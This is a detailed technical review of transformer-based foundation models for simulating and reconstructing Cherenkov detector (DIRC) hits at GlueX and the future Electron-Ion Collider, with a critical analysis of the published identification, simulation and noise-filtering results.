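Whether a given difference is large enough depends on how precisely the DIRC measures the angle. Ali, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Initial performance of the GlueX DIRC detector*, tested this with beam data at 3.5 GeV/c. Changing a pion to a kaon at that momentum shifts the whole light pattern by just one pixel. A single photon gave the angle to within 7.4 milliradians, which is almost as large as the difference itself. Averaging over N photons helps, but only up to a point:

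σ_track² = σ_photon²/N + σ_correlated²

The last term covers errors shared by all the photons of a track, which arise when the tracker gets the particle's direction slightly wrong or the detector is out of alignment. Ali and colleagues put it at 1.6 milliradians. With 27 photons, the formula gives a total error of about 2.1 milliradians, close to the 2.2 they measured directly. That resolution would separate pions from kaons by almost four standard deviations, but the full identification method achieved 3.0 standard deviations, partly because some errors are much larger than a bell curve would predict.

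If the same 2.2 milliradians applied at 6 GeV/c, the separation would be only 1.3 standard deviations. Even an unlimited number of photons would raise it only to 1.8, because the shared error would remain. This is one of the better reasons to combine the DIRC with the tracker, since the photons also carry information about the particle's direction that a joint model could use to correct the track. However, some of the shared error may come from poor alignment, and ordinary calibration could remove that part. In simulation, the shared error was 1.2 milliradians.

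### The look-up table

The GlueX DIRC reuses 4.9-meter silica bars from BaBar, a retired experiment at SLAC. The light bounces about a hundred times along the bar, then enters a box of distilled water, where mirrors direct it to the sensors.

GlueX uses geometrical reconstruction to get from the hits back to an angle, a method that *DeepRICH* (Fanelli and Pomponi, 2019) explains in detail. Before analyzing any data, physicists simulate many photons leaving each bar at different angles and follow them to the sensors. For every pixel, they store in a look-up table all the directions from which a photon could have arrived.

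When a real photon hits a pixel, the software retrieves the photon's possible directions and compares each with the direction of the particle's track to get a candidate Cherenkov angle. Most candidates are wrong and widely spread, but the correct ones cluster near the true angle. The software uses the whole set of angles to decide whether the particle is a pion or a kaon.

The method is fast and easy to check, but the table treats every photon as if it came from the center of the bar's end, because the exact exit point is unknown. An alternative program, FastDIRC, instead calculates the expected light pattern for each particle. Fanelli and Pomponi report that its angular resolution is about 30 percent better than the look-up table's, but that it takes 100 to 1,000 times as long.

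### The earlier neural networks

Fanelli and Pomponi designed DeepRICH to approach FastDIRC's accuracy at much higher speed. Its encoder compresses each hit into a short list of numbers, taking into account the particle's momentum, direction and position. A decoder is trained to rebuild the hits from these numbers, and a classifier uses them to choose between pion and kaon. Rebuilding the hits was mainly a way to make the numbers informative, an early version of the reasoning behind pre-training. Even the largest training set covered only simulated particles in a single bar, with momenta of 4 to 5 GeV/c and a limited range of angles.

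In *Deep(er) Reconstruction of Imaging Cherenkov Detectors with Swin Transformers and Normalizing Flow*, Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens (2024) extended the approach to all 48 bars and to momenta from 1 to 6.5 GeV/c. To identify particles, they used a Swin transformer, a network for analyzing images. They turned each track's hits into a mostly empty image of 48 by 144 pixels, with a second layer for arrival times. The network first compares small neighboring patches and then merges them, so it gradually relates hits farther apart.

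For simulation, they trained a normalizing flow, which turns random numbers into realistic hits through a series of reversible steps. Researchers can also run the flow backward to calculate how probable an observed hit is for a pion or a kaon. But the flow generates each photon independently and needs a separate procedure to set the number of photons per track. Each network took about 23 days to train.

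Both approaches beat the look-up table on simulated tracks, and the group's later foundation model scored higher still. These comparisons leave out FastDIRC, a slower conventional program that also avoids the table's simplification about where photons exit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding that simplification.

### How much data GlueX has

In its first phase, in 2017 and 2018, GlueX recorded about 270 billion events, which took up three petabytes. Belov and Afzal put the data from the beam's main energy range at 125 inverse picobarns. In that much data, a process with a cross section (a measure of how likely it is) of 10 nanobarns, near the low end of what GlueX studies, would have happened about 1.25 million times.

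The total is now much larger. The second phase ran from 2020 to 2023, with about two and a half times as many photons per second as the first, according to *Electromagnetic Production of Kaons on the Nucleon* (2026). The third phase doubles that rate. It was due to run through 2026, and Belov and Afzal expect to use data collected up to 2027. Li describes the data set as the world's largest for photoproduction in its energy range, but neither paper gives a total for the later phases.

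Some of these data suit Fanelli's project better than others. GlueX began regular data taking with the DIRC only in 2020, so the first phase contains no DIRC hits, and a test on recorded collisions that includes the DIRC has to use later data. The collaboration also upgraded the forward calorimeter for the third phase, and a model trained on the old version would probably need adjusting. The team also can't rely on the files that most GlueX physicists work with. Reconstruction reduced the first-phase data from three petabytes to just over 500 terabytes, and much of what it removed is the detail the new model is supposed to learn from.

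Simulation is the easier source of data. GlueX's software can simulate hits for the whole detector in the same format as real ones and add background hits from actual running. But the simulation doesn't always match the detector. In the first DIRC data, Ali and colleagues counted about 35 percent fewer photons than Geant4 predicted, because water had damaged the mirrors. Real tracks left 10 to 30 photons on average, depending on where they crossed the bars, while the simulated tracks Fanelli and colleagues used for their GlueX foundation model have about 50. The collaboration planned to protect the mirrors with glass, so later data may be closer to the simulation.

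Physicists can also obtain real particles of known type. When a φ meson decays into two kaons, or a ρ meson into two pions, physicists can identify the resulting particles from the balance of energy and momentum, without using the DIRC. Ali and colleagues used such decays to measure the DIRC's performance, and Fanelli's team could use them to check its model on recorded data.

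## A model of Cherenkov light for the Electron-Ion Collider

The Genesis project's design comes from a model of a DIRC, a detector planned for the Electron-Ion Collider. In 2025, Giroux and Fanelli called the model a "proto" foundation model, meaning an early step toward a large one. The model simulates the DIRC's hits, and with further training it can identify particles or pick out noise.

### The collider and its schedule

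The EIC's beams of electrons and nuclei will circulate in opposite directions around rings 2.4 miles in circumference and collide inside a house-sized detector called ePIC. A bunch of electrons will meet a bunch of nuclei every ten nanoseconds, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First Procurement Contract Complete for New EIC Detector* (2026). Physicists want to learn from these collisions how quarks and gluons give protons and neutrons their mass and spin.

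Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab are building the EIC in the tunnel of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which finished its last run in February 2026. They will keep one of RHIC's two ion rings. Workers began removing other equipment in April. Removing about 6,500 major components should take six years, according to Brookhaven's *Transformation of RHIC to EIC Begins*, although construction can go on at the same time.

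So far, the project has mostly been buying equipment that takes a long time to make. In January, the DOE approved a second round of these purchases, worth about $67 million. The approval also covers refurbishing silica DIRC bars from SLAC (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *DOE Approves Next Phase of Funding for Electron-Ion Collider*, 2026). By August, the project had completed its first early purchase contract, for 1,069 crystals that will go into one of ePIC's calorimeters.

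Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, estimated that the project would cost $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion and be complete in the last three months of 2035 (the first quarter of fiscal 2036). Physics Today's *A collider conversion* (2026) gives only the $2.8 billion figure. In November 2026, the collider was "about a decade away" from its first discoveries, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Electron-Ion Collider Is Driving Physics and Training Scientists* (2026).

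### The planned DIRC and the simulated tracks

The EIC's high-performance DIRC, or hpDIRC, will work on the same principle as the one at GlueX. Its main purpose is to separate pions from kaons. The Yellow Report, a 2022 document in which physicists set out what the EIC's detectors must achieve, requires a separation of three standard deviations (3σ) at about 6 GeV/c. Giroux, Martinez and Fanelli (2025), in *Generative Models for Fast Simulation of Cherenkov Detectors at the Electron-Ion Collider*, define separation as

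separation = 2 |μ_K − μ_π| / (σ_K + σ_π)

An identification method gives each track a score, and μ and σ are the average and spread of scores for kaons (K) and pions (π). If the scores follow bell curves and physicists draw the dividing line halfway between the averages, a separation of 3 means they misidentify about 7 percent of each type.

The Cherenkov angles differ by only 2.9 milliradians at 6 GeV/c, so a method that relied on the angle alone would need an error below 1 milliradian per track to meet this target. That is less than half the error physicists measured at GlueX.

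Giroux and colleagues had already simulated the tracks that the foundation model would learn from. They used Geant4 to send about 5 million pions and 5 million kaons through the hpDIRC, one at a time. The particles had momenta from 1 to 10 GeV/c and polar angles, measured from the beam line, from 25° to 160°. They used 70 percent of the tracks for training and divided the rest equally between checks during training and a final test.

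The ten million tracks are spread thinly over the range of momentum and angle. A cell 0.1 GeV/c wide in momentum and 1° wide in angle contains about 400 tracks of each type. The detector has 6,144 pixels. If a particle's light can reach half of them and the particle leaves 50 hits, there are roughly 10¹¹⁰ possible sets of pixels. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, so a model has to learn the general pattern.

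The simulated detector used for the results below is also simpler than the real one will be. Every particle crosses the middle of a single bar, there is no magnetic field, and the sensors produce no noise. Simulating one bar is reasonable because the bars form a barrel that looks the same from every side, but real particles will also cross bars away from the middle. The models receive each particle's momentum and angle directly, and neither paper describes adding the errors that a real tracker would make.

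### Two vocabularies instead of one

Each of the hpDIRC's 6,144 pixels has its own token. Giroux and Fanelli divided the time range into 5,920 bins, each about a quarter as wide as the smallest time difference the detector can resolve. When they narrowed the bins to a tenth of that difference, the model performed about the same.

The obvious next step would be to give every combination of pixel and time its own token, but the resulting vocabulary would be enormous:

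6,144 × 5,920 ≈ 36.4 million tokens

The model represents each token by 256 learned numbers, called an embedding. A vocabulary of 36.4 million tokens would need about 9.3 billion numbers, more than many complete language models contain. Giroux and Fanelli instead kept two separate vocabularies totaling 12,064 tokens, which need only about 3.1 million.

In a model of calorimeter showers, Birk and colleagues had handled the problem differently, by training a separate network to compress each hit's position and energy into a smaller vocabulary. Giroux and Fanelli wanted to avoid this compression because it makes the hits less precise, and a DIRC needs precise positions and times.

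### From a list of hits to a prediction

The model reads each track as two parallel lists, one of pixels (p) and one of times (t):

momentum, angle, start, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, end

momentum, angle, start, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, end

Momentum and angle come first so that every later prediction can depend on them. They enter as continuous numbers, so the researchers didn't have to bin them. A track can have up to 250 hits, and the model learns to predict when the list ends.

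The next step combines the two lists through cross-attention, a form of the weighting that transformers use. From the time at position i, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ. From the pixel at each position j, it calculates a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. It rescales all queries and keys to the same length and compares them to get a set of weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(g qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σ exp(g qᵢ·kₗ)

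output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here g is a number the model learns, and the sums run only over positions up to i, so the model can't use hits it has yet to predict. A pixel whose key points in nearly the same direction as the query gets a large weight. The model makes eight such comparisons in parallel and passes the result through further standard transformer layers.

Giroux and Fanelli started from the times because light that takes a longer path through the bar arrives later, so a photon's arrival time limits which pixels it could have reached. They used the rescaling to keep the weights focused. They feared that without it, the model might produce the most common pattern over all momenta and angles instead of the pattern for the given track.

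To predict the next hit, the model has two small output layers, or heads. One gives a probability for every pixel and the other for every time bin. Training minimizes

loss = −log P(correct pixel) − log P(correct time)

To simulate a track, the model draws a pixel and a time from these probabilities, adds them to the lists, and repeats until it draws the end token.

The separate heads draw pixel and time independently, so they can produce impossible combinations. Suppose the next photon is equally likely to arrive early at pixel A or late at pixel B. Even if each head learns its own probabilities perfectly, half of the simulated photons will arrive early at B or late at A, which real photons never do. The error is probably smaller in practice, because the model generates hits in order of time and the previous hits narrow down when the next one can arrive. Giroux and Fanelli call the split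 vocabularies an approximation and expect it to work for most detectors with pixels.

It is also unclear how much one hit helps predict the next. Earlier models from the group generated every photon independently and still reproduced the overall pattern well, which suggests that each hit depends mainly on the particle's momentum and angle. Giroux and Fanelli acknowledge that predicting the "next" Cherenkov photon is highly ambiguous. Earlier hits could be more useful on real data because they could help the model correct for errors in the track's direction.

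### The other two tasks

Identification and noise filtering each have their own output layer in place of the two heads.

| Task | What the output layer predicts | Decisions per track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The next pixel and the next time | One pair for each hit |
| Particle identification | Pion or kaon | One |
| Noise filtering | Real photon or noise | One for each hit |

The identifier bases its output on an extra token at the start of the track, which collects information from all the hits. The noise filter classifies each hit separately. Since most hits are real, a filter could achieve a low loss during training by labeling nearly every hit real. To prevent this, Giroux and Fanelli used a focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss for each hit by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A hit with p = 0.9 keeps 1 percent of its usual loss,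 while one with p = 0.5 keeps 25 percent, so training concentrates on the difficult cases.

The three tasks use the same network design and can start from the same pre-trained weights, but a laboratory that wanted all three would still have to train and store a separate set of weights for each. It would have only one design to maintain, and training would be shorter where pre-training helps.

### Experts for pions and kaons

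Pions and kaons leave slightly different patterns, and the group's earlier simulations used a separate model for each. Giroux and Fanelli combined the two models into one using a mixture of experts. The mixture computes z = Σ Rᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where Rᵢ is the router's weight for expert Eᵢ and the sum includes only the experts assigned to the particle being simulated. The version with four experts has two for pions and two for kaons, so the router only divides the weight between the two experts for that particle. Both particle types share the attention layers, which make up much of the rest of the model.

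A router can fall into the habit of giving one expert nearly all the weight, so that the other learns nothing. Giroux and Fanelli discouraged this by adding a load-balancing loss:

L_balance = Σ (Rᵢ − 1/k)²

Here k is the number of available experts, in this case two. If the router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is

(0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero.

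This loss may keep the experts from specializing. Fanelli and colleagues later described it as enforcing equal use of the experts for each token, and the formula has that effect. One expert might become good at early photons and the other at late ones, with the router giving the better expert a weight of 0.9 each time. Both might then do the same amount of work over a whole track, but every token would still add 0.32 to the loss. The loss is lowest when the router always averages the two experts equally, and the average of two small networks is mathematically the same as one network twice as wide. How close the model came to this depends on how heavily the researchers weighted the balancing loss.

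In the tests, a model with two experts, a model with four experts, and separate networks for each particle performed about equally well. This supports the researchers' claim that one model can simulate both particles without mixing them up. It doesn't show that experts can develop useful specialties without being assigned them. That ability would matter more for the Genesis project if its experts have to divide up data from several detectors without fixed assignments.

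Fixed routing also requires knowing the particle type in advance. This works for simulation, where the user chooses the particle, but not for identification, where the model has to determine the type. Giroux and Fanelli therefore replaced the experts with a single network for identification and set its starting weights to the average of the experts' weights.

### How realistic the simulated hits are

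Giroux and Fanelli first compared the model's simulated hits with Geant4's at 3, 6 and 9 GeV/c. The number of photons per track, which the group's normalizing flows could not learn, agreed well, with a slight shortfall at polar angles below about 100°. The distribution over the pixels also matched closely at 6 GeV/c, as did the arrival times up to about 100 nanoseconds. The agreement was worse for the few photons that arrive later.

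These comparisons combine many tracks, so they could miss small differences between pions and kaons. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test based on FastDIRC, the conventional program that compares a track's hits with the expected light pattern for each particle. For every momentum and angle, they gave the program 800,000 reference photons per particle type and used it to identify tracks from Geant4. They changed only the source of the reference photons, which was Geant4, the normalizing flow or the new model. Any loss of separation had to come from flaws in the simulated photons.

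The new model did worse than Geant4 and the normalizing flow at both 3 and 6 GeV/c. The flow had come close to 3σ at 6 GeV/c. For fast simulation, the simpler, older flow was still more accurate by the measure that matters most for identification.

Giroux and colleagues had already explained that this test is hard because generative models tend to smooth out the patterns they learn. At high momentum, the patterns for pions and kaons differ by only a few pixels, so even slight smoothing makes them overlap. The flow's errors looked much smaller in a test over the whole range of momenta and angles, where its scores differed from Geant4's by about 1 percent.

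Some of the new model's smoothing may come from the way it draws hits. Giroux and Fanelli used a temperature of 1.05, which makes unlikely choices slightly more likely. If two pixels had probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, this setting would change them to about 89 and 11 percent. The researchers think better settings could improve the results without retraining, and they hope for further gains from a larger model and more data. The independent output heads are another possible cause. The normalizing flow, by contrast, generates each photon's position and time together, which preserves the connection between them.

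Giroux and Fanelli found that the new model captured one fine detail, the kaleidoscopic effect, better than the flow did, but not yet everywhere. In this effect, some pixels receive more light than their neighbors when a particle crosses the bar close to the readout. The flow blurs these differences because it treats position as continuous, while a model with a token for each pixel can reproduce them.

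The flow is also fast, needing about 2 microseconds per detected photon on a graphics processor, compared with about 2,000 for Geant4 on a single processor core. Giroux and colleagues admit that this comparison favors the flow, since a few hundred cores running Geant4 would be just as fast. Giroux and Fanelli published no times for the new model, but it is probably slower than the flow because it has to generate a track's hits one after another, while the flow can generate them all at once.

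### Identifying pions and kaons

The model was more successful at identification. After fine-tuning, it separated pions from kaons by more than the required 3σ at about 6 GeV/c, averaged over the polar angle. A method based on the normalizing flow also met this requirement. At 3 GeV/c, the new model's separation was roughly double the flow's, but Giroux and Fanelli point out that this is of limited use because pions and kaons are already easy to tell apart at that momentum. They plan to focus later models on higher momenta. The new model's performance varied more with the polar angle than the flow's did, and the researchers are not sure why.

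Noise, curved tracks and tracker errors will all reduce the separation in the finished detector, so it may not meet the 3σ requirement even though the simulation did. The doubling at 3 GeV/c is also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured separation from the networks' own scores. Those scores don't have to follow bell curves, so doubling the separation may not reduce errors by the amount the usual formula predicts. A direct count of misidentified particles would be easier to compare.

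To test whether pre-training helped, Giroux and Fanelli trained identifiers from three starting points: random weights, a model that had learned to simulate one type of particle, and the four-expert model. They kept all other training settings the same. Both pre-trained versions learned faster than the one that started from random weights and ended up slightly more accurate.

This is evidence that what a network learns from simulating hits carries over to identifying particles. The benefit was small, though, and the comparison leaves out the computing time used for pre-training, so someone who only wants an identifier would save nothing overall. The researchers also had millions of labeled tracks, whereas foundation models are usually expected to reduce the need for labels. They could have tested that by fine-tuning on, say, 1 percent of the tracks.

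### Why pre-training didn't help with noise

Light sensors sometimes fire without any light, a problem that grows as radiation damages them. Giroux and Fanelli added random noise of this kind to the simulated tracks at a rate of 100 kilohertz per square centimeter, so that it made up 8 to 10 percent of all hits. They generated new noise throughout training and tested the filter on 50 noisy versions of each track.

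The filter separated noise from real photons well, with an AUC of about 0.99. Its average precision, which measures how many of the hits it flags are noise, was about 90 percent. Average precision is lower because noise is rare. For example, if 90 of 1,000 hits were noise, a filter might catch 81 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 910 real photons. Its false alarm rate would be only 1 percent, but one in ten flagged hits would be a real photon.

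Pre-training gave the noise filter no useful benefit, as a filter that started from a pre-trained simulation model performed marginally worse than one that started from random weights. Giroux and Fanelli attribute this to the different demands of the tasks. To simulate a track, a model has to learn patterns that extend over the whole track, and these also help to identify the particle. A noise filter, they argue, classifies each hit from its immediate surroundings, so the network first has to partly "unlearn" its focus on the whole track.

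This is plausible but doesn't fit the task very well. A noise hit has an ordinary pixel and time, just like a real one. It stands out only if a photon from the particle was unlikely to reach that pixel at that moment, which depends on the particle's momentum and angle and perhaps on the other hits. A simulation model learns these probabilities. Giroux and Fanelli also say that the random noise forces the filter to learn from context, so pre-training should have helped it.

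A simpler explanation is that the filter had so many labeled examples that its starting point hardly mattered. An identifier gets one label per track, but a filter gets one per hit, so a track with 50 hits gives it 50 labels. New random noise, which is easy to generate, adds further variety. The filter's AUC of 0.99 also left little room for improvement. This would explain why pre-training helped identification slightly and didn't help filtering, even if no unlearning took place.

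The pre-training may have been a poor match for filtering in other ways. The simulation model was trained on data without noise, and it was trained to predict each hit from earlier ones, whereas a filter can also use later hits. It was also trained on only one of the two particle types, but this can't be the whole reason, because identifiers that started from the same kind of pre-training did improve.

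Training both filters on 1 percent of the labeled tracks, then 10 percent, then all of them could help decide between these explanations. If the pre-trained filter did better only when labels were scarce, the abundance of labels would probably explain the original result. If it never did better, unlearning or a poor match would be more likely. Adding noise to the tracks during pre-training would then show whether the match was the problem.

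The answer matters for the Genesis project because reconstructing a whole collision requires many decisions about single hits, especially which particle left each one. If learning to simulate hits is poor preparation for these decisions, the team may need a different kind of pre-training. If plentiful labels only hid the benefit of pre-training, it could still help on recorded GlueX data, where reliable labels are scarce. Fanelli and colleagues did not test this with their next model, for the GlueX DIRC. They accepted the 2025 result and trained the model's noise filter from random weights.

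## The same design applied to the GlueX DIRC

In April 2026, Fanelli and colleagues applied the EIC model's design to the DIRC already operating at GlueX. This work is the closest the Genesis project has to a pilot study. The model distinguished pions from kaons better than any method they compared it with, but its simulated hits were clearly less accurate than Geant4's. All the tracks came from simulation, and the model worked with only one detector.

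The paper is dated April 29, two days before the deadline for Phase I applications and 12 weeks before the DOE announced its selections, so the Genesis award did not pay for the work. The researchers credit National Science Foundation grant 2443510. The funding database FindGrants lists that grant as a project to map the inside of protons and neutrons using data from CLAS12, another Jefferson Lab detector. That description matches Fanelli's CAREER award.

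### The simulated tracks and the model

The team reused about 700,000 Geant4 tracks per particle type from its 2024 work on the same detector. The particles had momenta from 0.5 to 6.5 GeV/c and travelled within 11° of the beam in all directions around it, so together they crossed all 48 bars. In 2024, Fanelli and colleagues matched each particle's hits to a track from the simulated drift chambers and used the momentum those chambers measured. The GlueX tracks therefore seem to include some of the tracker errors that the EIC tracks lacked.

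The GlueX data are also much sparser. The EIC data set contained about 5 million tracks of each type, all in one bar. The 700,000 GlueX tracks are spread over 48 bars, which leaves about 14,600 per bar, hundreds of times fewer. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because neighboring bars produce similar patterns and the model can use data from one bar to learn about another.

The design needed few changes. The GlueX model has about 5,700 tokens for pixels and about as many for time, which is divided into 0.06-nanosecond bins. It receives a third number for each track, the angle around the beam, and accepts up to 180 hits. As in the larger EIC version, two of its four experts handle pions and two handle kaons.

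With so few tracks, the model tended to overfit, memorizing its training examples instead of learning the general pattern. To counter this, Fanelli and colleagues randomly moved some hits to an adjacent pixel within the same light sensor during training and shifted arrival times by up to a nanosecond either way. The pixel shifts are as large as the change in the light pattern when a kaon replaces a pion at 3.5 GeV/c, which is just one pixel. But the random shifts go in different directions and largely cancel over a track's hits, while a change of particle moves the hits together. The researchers found the method "highly effective", but published no score for the model without it.

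### Identifying pions and kaons

Fanelli and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen kaon a more kaon-like score than a randomly chosen pion. One minus the AUC is the share of kaon-pion pairs that the method puts in the wrong order.

| Method | Training data | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, pre-trained | Geant4 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
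| Foundation model, random starting weights | Geant4 | 0.935 | 6.5% |
| Normalizing flows | Geant4 | 0.933 | 6.7% |
| Swin transformer | Geant4 | 0.932 | 6.8% |
| Foundation model, random starting weights | Hits simulated by the foundation model | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| Geometrical reconstruction | None (look-up table) | 0.871 | 12.9% |

The pre-trained model made 63 percent fewer ordering mistakes than geometrical reconstruction, the standard method at GlueX, and 28 percent fewer than the normalizing flows. Both differences exceed the uncertainty, which the team had put at no more than 0.5 percent for the 2024 scores. All the neural networks performed about equally well below about 3 GeV/c, and the foundation model's lead comes from higher momenta, where physicists most need help.

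These scores average over momenta spread evenly across the range, but real collisions do not produce an even spread. In an analysis where most kaons are slow, the new model would offer little advantage over the older networks. The AUC also gives equal weight to pions and kaons. If a reaction produced ten pions for every kaon, a method that kept 90 percent of the kaons and wrongly accepted 10 percent of the pions would yield a sample with more pions than kaons. Physicists doing such an analysis would want to know how many pions pass the cutoff they use.

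### How much pre-training contributed

The table includes two foundation models that learned from Geant4 tracks. The one that started from random weights scored 0.935, almost the same as the Swin transformer and the flows, so the new design by itself brought no clear improvement in identification. The other scored 0.952, and that gain came from how the researchers trained it.

Fanelli and colleagues credit pre-training with the difference of 0.017, which they round to 2 percent. They describe randomly shifting the hits when they present the pre-trained identifier, but they do not say whether they did the same for the model with random starting weights, which appears later in a test of the simulated hits. If they did not, the shifts could account for some or all of the gain, since they were meant to fix a problem that lowers this same score. The same doubt applies to the comparison with the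 Swin transformer, because the 2024 paper describes other measures against overfitting but no shifts of this kind.

Even so, pre-training probably helped. In the EIC study, Giroux and Fanelli changed only the starting weights and found a slight gain. A larger gain at GlueX would make sense because labels are scarcer there. Each track has only one label for an identifier to learn from but about 50 hits for a simulation model to predict, so pre-training gets more out of the same tracks.

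Training four identifiers would settle the matter: two with pre-training and two without, with the shifts applied to one of each pair. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. This should be easy for the team, because starting an identifier from pre-trained weights takes one extra option in the training command, according to the code page for the EIC version, ai4eic's *FM4DIRC*. The GlueX code is also public, and the researchers offer the tracks on request, so another group could run the comparison.

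The answer affects what the Genesis team should expect from a larger model. If pre-training produced the gain, learning to simulate several detectors might improve identification further. If the shifts produced it, the team could get the same improvement from a conventional network with much less computation.

### How realistic the simulated hits are

To test the model as a fast simulation, Fanelli and colleagues had it generate twice as many tracks as were in the original training set. They trained a new identifier on these tracks and tested it on Geant4 tracks. It scored 0.904, compared with 0.935 for the identifier trained on Geant4 tracks, which suggests that the generated hits did not preserve every difference between pions and kaons.

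The researchers call this gap of about 3 percent modest, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rises by almost half, from 6.5 to 9.6 percent. Most of the gap comes from tracks above 3 GeV/c, where the generated patterns for pions and kaons blur together. The model would therefore underestimate how well the DIRC separates fast kaons from pions.

The model also did worse where it had few training tracks, such as at bar 43, where its patterns had the right general shape but were visibly less accurate. The way the team generated the tracks may explain the shortage. If the tracks were evenly spread in angle from the beam, they would be sparser at larger angles, because the ring between 10° and 11° would contain as many tracks as the ring between 2° and 3° but cover about four times the area.

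The model reproduced Geant4's photon counts well in every bar for both particles, without the separate procedure that the normalizing flow needs.

Speed could be a problem. In his 2026 talk, Fanelli gave a time of roughly 0.02 seconds per track for the EIC version. At the speed Giroux and colleagues measured on a single processor core, Geant4 takes about 0.1 seconds for a track with 50 hits, only five times as long. The 2024 flow for GlueX needs about half a microsecond per hit, or 25 microseconds for the same track. Better software could greatly narrow this difference. For calorimeters, the group used standard language-model techniques, such as storing intermediate results instead of recalculating them, to generate a shower in about 10 milliseconds. An earlier model of the same general type took 3 seconds.

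### Would more data close the gap?

Fanelli and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of data rather than to the design. They describe 0.904 as a lower bound on what the model can achieve and expect a larger and more even training set to bring its output closer to Geant4's. The weakness at bar 43 fits this explanation, as does the fact that transformers generally improve with more data.

Earlier results suggest that data are not the whole explanation. In 2024, Fanelli and colleagues tested their normalizing flow in nearly the same way, with the same tracks. A Swin transformer trained on the flow's hits did as well overall as one trained on Geant4's, although the two disagreed somewhat at certain momenta. The Swin transformer identified particles about as well as the classifier in the new test, so a gap of similar size should have appeared in its results. The older generator thus learned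 more from the same 700,000 tracks. However, Giroux told the EIC community in July 2026 that the group's flows smooth the patterns and can make different particles look more alike.

The EIC model is the other reason to doubt the researchers' explanation. It had far more tracks for a single bar, but its hits still gave poorer separation than those of the flow or Geant4. That test used a different detector and identification method, so it doesn't rule out a simple lack of data, but it does make that explanation less likely.

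Both the data and the design probably matter. The flow treats a hit's position as continuous, so the closeness of neighboring pixels is built in. The foundation model gives each pixel an unrelated token and has to learn from examples which ones are neighbors. More tracks would help with that, but they would not remove the error that comes from drawing each hit's pixel and time independently. The time bins may also be finer than necessary. According to Ali and colleagues, the GlueX sensors measure arrival times to about 0.8 nanoseconds. That is 13 times the width of a bin, so the few training examples are spread over many tokens that the detector can hardly distinguish.

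The team could find out by simulating more tracks and repeating the test at several sizes, such as 700,000, 1.4 million, 2.8 million and 5.6 million per particle type. If the gap kept shrinking, the researchers would be right. If it leveled off, the next step would be to have the model choose the time first and then a pixel that fits it. Ten million tracks at 0.1 seconds each would take about 280 hours on a single core, or less than three hours on a hundred cores. Simulating the whole GlueX detector takes longer than simulating a DIRC alone, but a university computing center could handle even ten times that computing time. The researchers could also use a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on an identifier. Fanelli's talk describes one based on data compression, in which differences between simulated and reference hits appear as extra bits.

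### Filtering out noise

To test noise filtering, the researchers added random hits at a rate of 25 kilohertz per square centimeter, a quarter of the EIC rate, to reflect conditions at GlueX. The filter's AUC was 0.971 for both pions and kaons, and its average precision was 0.869 for pions and 0.868 for kaons. The EIC filter had done better, with an AUC of about 0.99 and an average precision of about 0.90.

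A lower noise rate might seem to make the task easier, but the GlueX sensors cover a larger area and the model allows for a longer range of arrival times. Each of the two light boxes has 5,760 pixels of 0.36 square centimeters. If the noise is spread over all of them and over the model's full range of 330 nanoseconds, the expected number of noise hits per track is

5,760 × 0.36 cm² × 25,000 per cm² per second × 330 × 10⁻⁹ seconds ≈ 17

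With about 50 real photons per track, noise would make up a quarter of all hits, compared with 8 to 10 percent in the EIC study. The GlueX sensors also measure time less precisely than the EIC's will (to 0.8 nanoseconds, against 0.1), so a noise hit is more likely to fall where a real photon could have arrived. Fanelli and colleagues averaged their scores over all momenta, while the EIC scores were for fixed momenta. The lower GlueX scores may therefore reflect a harder task rather than a worse filter.

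### What carried over from the EIC model

The researchers write that their framework "transfers effectively" to GlueX. They transferred only the design, training the GlueX model from scratch on GlueX tracks without reusing anything the EIC model had learned. Knowing that one design works for two DIRCs saves other groups from having to invent their own. But the Genesis project hopes to adapt a trained model from GlueX to the EIC, which the study did not test.

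Giroux and Fanelli named such a test as a goal in 2025. They expected the physics of the two detectors to be similar enough for a model trained on one to help with the other. The sensors have different layouts, so the pixel tokens would not match, and the researchers would have to replace the model's first and last layers and keep the ones between. GlueX would be a good place to try this, because if a shortage of tracks limits the GlueX model, training first on the ten million EIC tracks should help.

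The study also does not test the project's main use of experts, which is to represent detector systems. Its experts represent pions and kaons instead, and they operate only when the model simulates hits, the task where it fell short. For identification, the team again averaged the experts into a single ordinary network, so the study's best result, 0.952, comes from a model without a mixture of experts.

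The group's work on calorimeters is a closer precedent because it reused trained weights. In *Generalizable Foundation Models for Calorimetry via Mixtures-of-Experts and Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning*, Cardona-Giraldo, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to simulate the showers that photons cause in tungsten and tantalum, with one expert for each metal. To add lead, they froze the rest of the model and trained one new expert, starting from a copy of the tantalum expert. With only 1,000 lead showers, the results agreed within the uncertainties with those from the full training set of 760,000.

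Switching from photons to electrons was harder. Besides adding a new expert, the researchers had to adjust the attention layers and add new output layers, and they needed about 50,000 showers for good agreement. When they moved the electron model from tungsten to lead, the showers started at the wrong depth. They corrected this afterward by shifting the three most energetic deposits in each shower deeper into the calorimeter.

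A new expert can apparently handle a change of material, which alters a shower's size and depth but not its basic structure. It performs poorly when the relations between hits change, and those relations differ far more between a DIRC and a drift chamber than between photons and electrons in the same calorimeter. The Genesis team will probably need more than one new expert for each detector it adds, and the large reduction in training data seen with lead may not extend to those detectors.

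### From simulated to recorded tracks

In September 2025, Justin Stevens, a William & Mary physicist and co-author of the GlueX study, described the earlier networks in *Status and Performance of the DIRC* as a proof of principle with simulations of single particles. The 2026 study improved the scores but used the same tracks, so the description still applies.

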